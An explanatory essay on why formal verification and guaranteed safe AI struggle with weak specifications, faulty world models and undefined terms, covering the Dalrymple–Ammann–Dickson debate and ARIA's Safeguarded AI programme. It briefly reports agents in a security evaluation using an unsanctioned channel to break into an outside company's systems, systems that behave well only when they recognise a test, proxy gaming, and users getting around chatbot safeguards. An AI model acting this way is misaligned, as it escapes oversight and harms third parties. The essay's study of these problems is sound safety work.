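Language models make it easy to write specifications, including weak ones. For example, the specification "the output is in ascending order" is too weak for a program that sorts a list, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input.

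*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, tests whether specifications written by models accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. The best model's specifications passed for only about half of the tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, so this figure is weak evidence about current ones. The test is still useful, but it works only where somebody already knows which outputs are wrong.

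More recent tools for agents have similar problems. When VIGIL's language model dropped the word "bulk" from a rule, the resulting false alarm exposed the error. The PocketFlow rule that held only because the list of tool calls was always empty raised no alarm, but a vacuity check that looked for a run with at least one tool call would have caught the problem.

No proof can establish that a formula matches an English sentence, because a proof needs both to be stated formally. If one language model writes the formula, a second can translate it back into English for comparison, but the second may repeat the first's mistake. The person who gave the instruction still has to decide whether the result is what they meant.

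### Events outside the model

A system with a correct specification and a correct proof can still fail if the model of its surroundings is wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. Most were in the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, and none was in the verified protocols. In one system, the proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but real networks sometimes do.

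The bugs were concentrated in a small part of each system, where testers can look for them, so they do not show that the proofs were useless. But a user who took "verified" to mean "free of bugs" would have been wrong about all three systems.

An AI agent may also look for ways around an assumption. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a security evaluation communicated through an unsanctioned channel and broke into an outside company's systems, as the evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Even a valid proof that each agent was harmless on its own would not have ruled this out, because the proof's model would have assumed that agents never receive messages from one another.

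One remedy is to verify the code itself, where possible, instead of a separate model of it. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, a second tool verifies the same function that the working software calls to make its decisions, so there is no separate copy that could come to differ from the code. This works for the inside of a program but not for wind, traffic or other people's computers, which engineers can only model.

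For complex environments, researchers may train a world model to predict the result of each possible action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to establish safety, because errors can also enter through the sensors, the memory, the choice of plan or later updates. A planner can also make a small prediction error serious. Suppose a model predicts 999 of 1,000 routes correctly but wrongly shows the last one as a safe shortcut. A planner that looks for the fastest safe route will choose that one.

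Assumptions can also become false after the proof is finished. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, recommends keeping a list of the assumptions and remaining unknowns behind each conclusion, and measuring how quickly people learn that an assumption has failed. For the hovering drone, the list would include the assumed wind limit. If the owner moved the drone to a windier site, the certificate would need to be suspended until somebody had checked the new site's wind records.

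### "Harm", "deception" and "pedestrian"

Some goals are hard to formalise even with a perfect model of the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm, so no definition would satisfy everyone.

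Deception raises the same difficulty about beliefs. FormalJudge's rule about undisclosed tool errors is precise and useful, but an agent that merely misread the error message would also count as deceptive. An agent that deceived a user when no tool had failed would not violate the rule.

"Brake for pedestrians" is hard to specify formally for a self-driving car, because the car's camera supplies only pixel values, and no known formula over pixels separates a child on a scooter from a picture of a child on the side of a bus. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying what the whole car must do instead of what its image classifier must recognise. The rule could be to keep a minimum distance from every object, whatever it is. The car may then also brake for an empty cardboard box, and the proof that it follows the rule depends on the sensors detecting every object.

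Engineers often use such substitutes, called proxies, for things they cannot define. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that normally tracks harm well may stop doing so once an AI system optimises for it. A company that measured a chatbot's harm by the number of complaints, for example, might end up with a chatbot that discourages people from complaining.

Another option is to learn the specification from examples of human choices. However, different goals can lead to the same choices, so even infinitely many examples may fit several specifications. The learned specification may also be a neural network that nobody can read, in which case nobody would know what rule a proof about it refers to.

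A formula can also hide the difficulty behind a name. Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, proposes that every routing decision for a self-driving car must come with an explanation e that satisfies

comprehensible(e) and supports(e, decision)

with a further condition that people can override the decision. The formula leaves "comprehensible" undefined, so a verifier needs a program or a person to decide which explanations qualify. If a program simply marked every explanation under 50 words as comprehensible, the proof would go through. Salehi Fathabadi uses the term "certification theatre" for systems that meet formal requirements without addressing people's concerns, and proposes that those affected help to write the specifications and review the assumptions. The proposal is illustrative, and nobody has yet tested whether it would prevent such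 shortcuts.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications and models are hard to write, but argue that dangerous AI systems should have them. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, combines a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm.

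They argue mainly that testing cannot provide enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. Other kinds of engineering became safer once theory improved. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas the modern failure rate is below 0.4 per cent per decade.

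Their examples range from tasks close to ordinary software verification to tasks that would need large advances in science.

| Task | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a program from one language to another | The new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain security flaws | The permitted inputs and what an attacker can do |
| Drive a car | A ranked set of rules, with a smaller core for unfamiliar situations | Roads, weather, vehicles and people |
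| Diagnose illness | A precise diagnosis and effective treatment | The human body and its environment |

Engineers can write down both the specification and the model for the first task. For the last, no complete model of the human body exists, and people can dispute what counts as "effective treatment".

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues that proofs of this kind will only ever be about simplified and uncertain versions of the world. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers his objections. One concerns the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal tools to check its software for bugs, but the result did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the starting conditions of a complicated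 physical system.

Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it may be enough to know that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. The hovering drone's proof similarly holds for any gust up to a limit, so it doesn't require predicting the weather. A runtime monitor and a cautious fallback can guard against errors in the model.

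A model can also be too cautious. If a model of a road lets other drivers do anything at all, no car is provably safe, because another driver could always ram it. To prove anything useful, engineers have to rule out some behaviour, and they may rule out something that happens. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related limit for software. No automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one if "dangerous" depends on what a program computes. A finite list of forbidden programs cannot block all the dangerous ones, and a list of permitted programs can do so only by blocking many harmless ones too.

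The dispute about DNA is an example. Dickson considers it unrealistic to expect a machine that provably cannot make dangerous DNA. According to Ammann, Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann suggests checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann acknowledges that it is beyond current capabilities. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, offers a simpler plan in a comment on the post. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and engineers would prove that the machine makes nothing else. That proof seems much more feasible because it leaves the hard question of what is dangerous to the board.

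Dickson also objects that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can itself contain a probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubts about the model could enter the result. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

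(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1 per cent, this gives about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε with evidence about the real world.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that using a world model and a specification only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality, and he would rather see researchers examine particular threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Both points are right, because an explicit assumption is easier to check than a hidden one but can still be false.

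The two sides are closer on where the method applies. Ammann concedes that it is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and recommends it for areas such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds responds in the comments that advocates use narrow, well-understood areas to argue that the method is feasible, but use the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

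### What has been built since

The largest attempt at a demonstration is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA originally planned to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would check the actions of other systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme's success depended on showing that the gatekeeper works in a safety-critical area, such as energy networks or clinical trials.

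That demonstration has not happened as planned. ARIA cancelled the second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general verification tools. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. These reasons do not show that the original method fails, but the request for a demonstration on a physical system remains unanswered.

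Some of the first projects continue. One team, working on medicine supplies, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build, test and scale up AI tools for those uses. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings together with a simpler version that a verifier can analyse. It cites methods that measure the error between the two. Measuring this error would help show where a proof stops applying, but the approach remains a proposal.

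AI has become much better at writing proofs. Dickson expected this, but also expected models and specifications to remain the harder part. Ammann now similarly writes that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions while they write a specification. In 2026, ARIA also invited teams to attack verified components, which can reveal events that the proofs left out.
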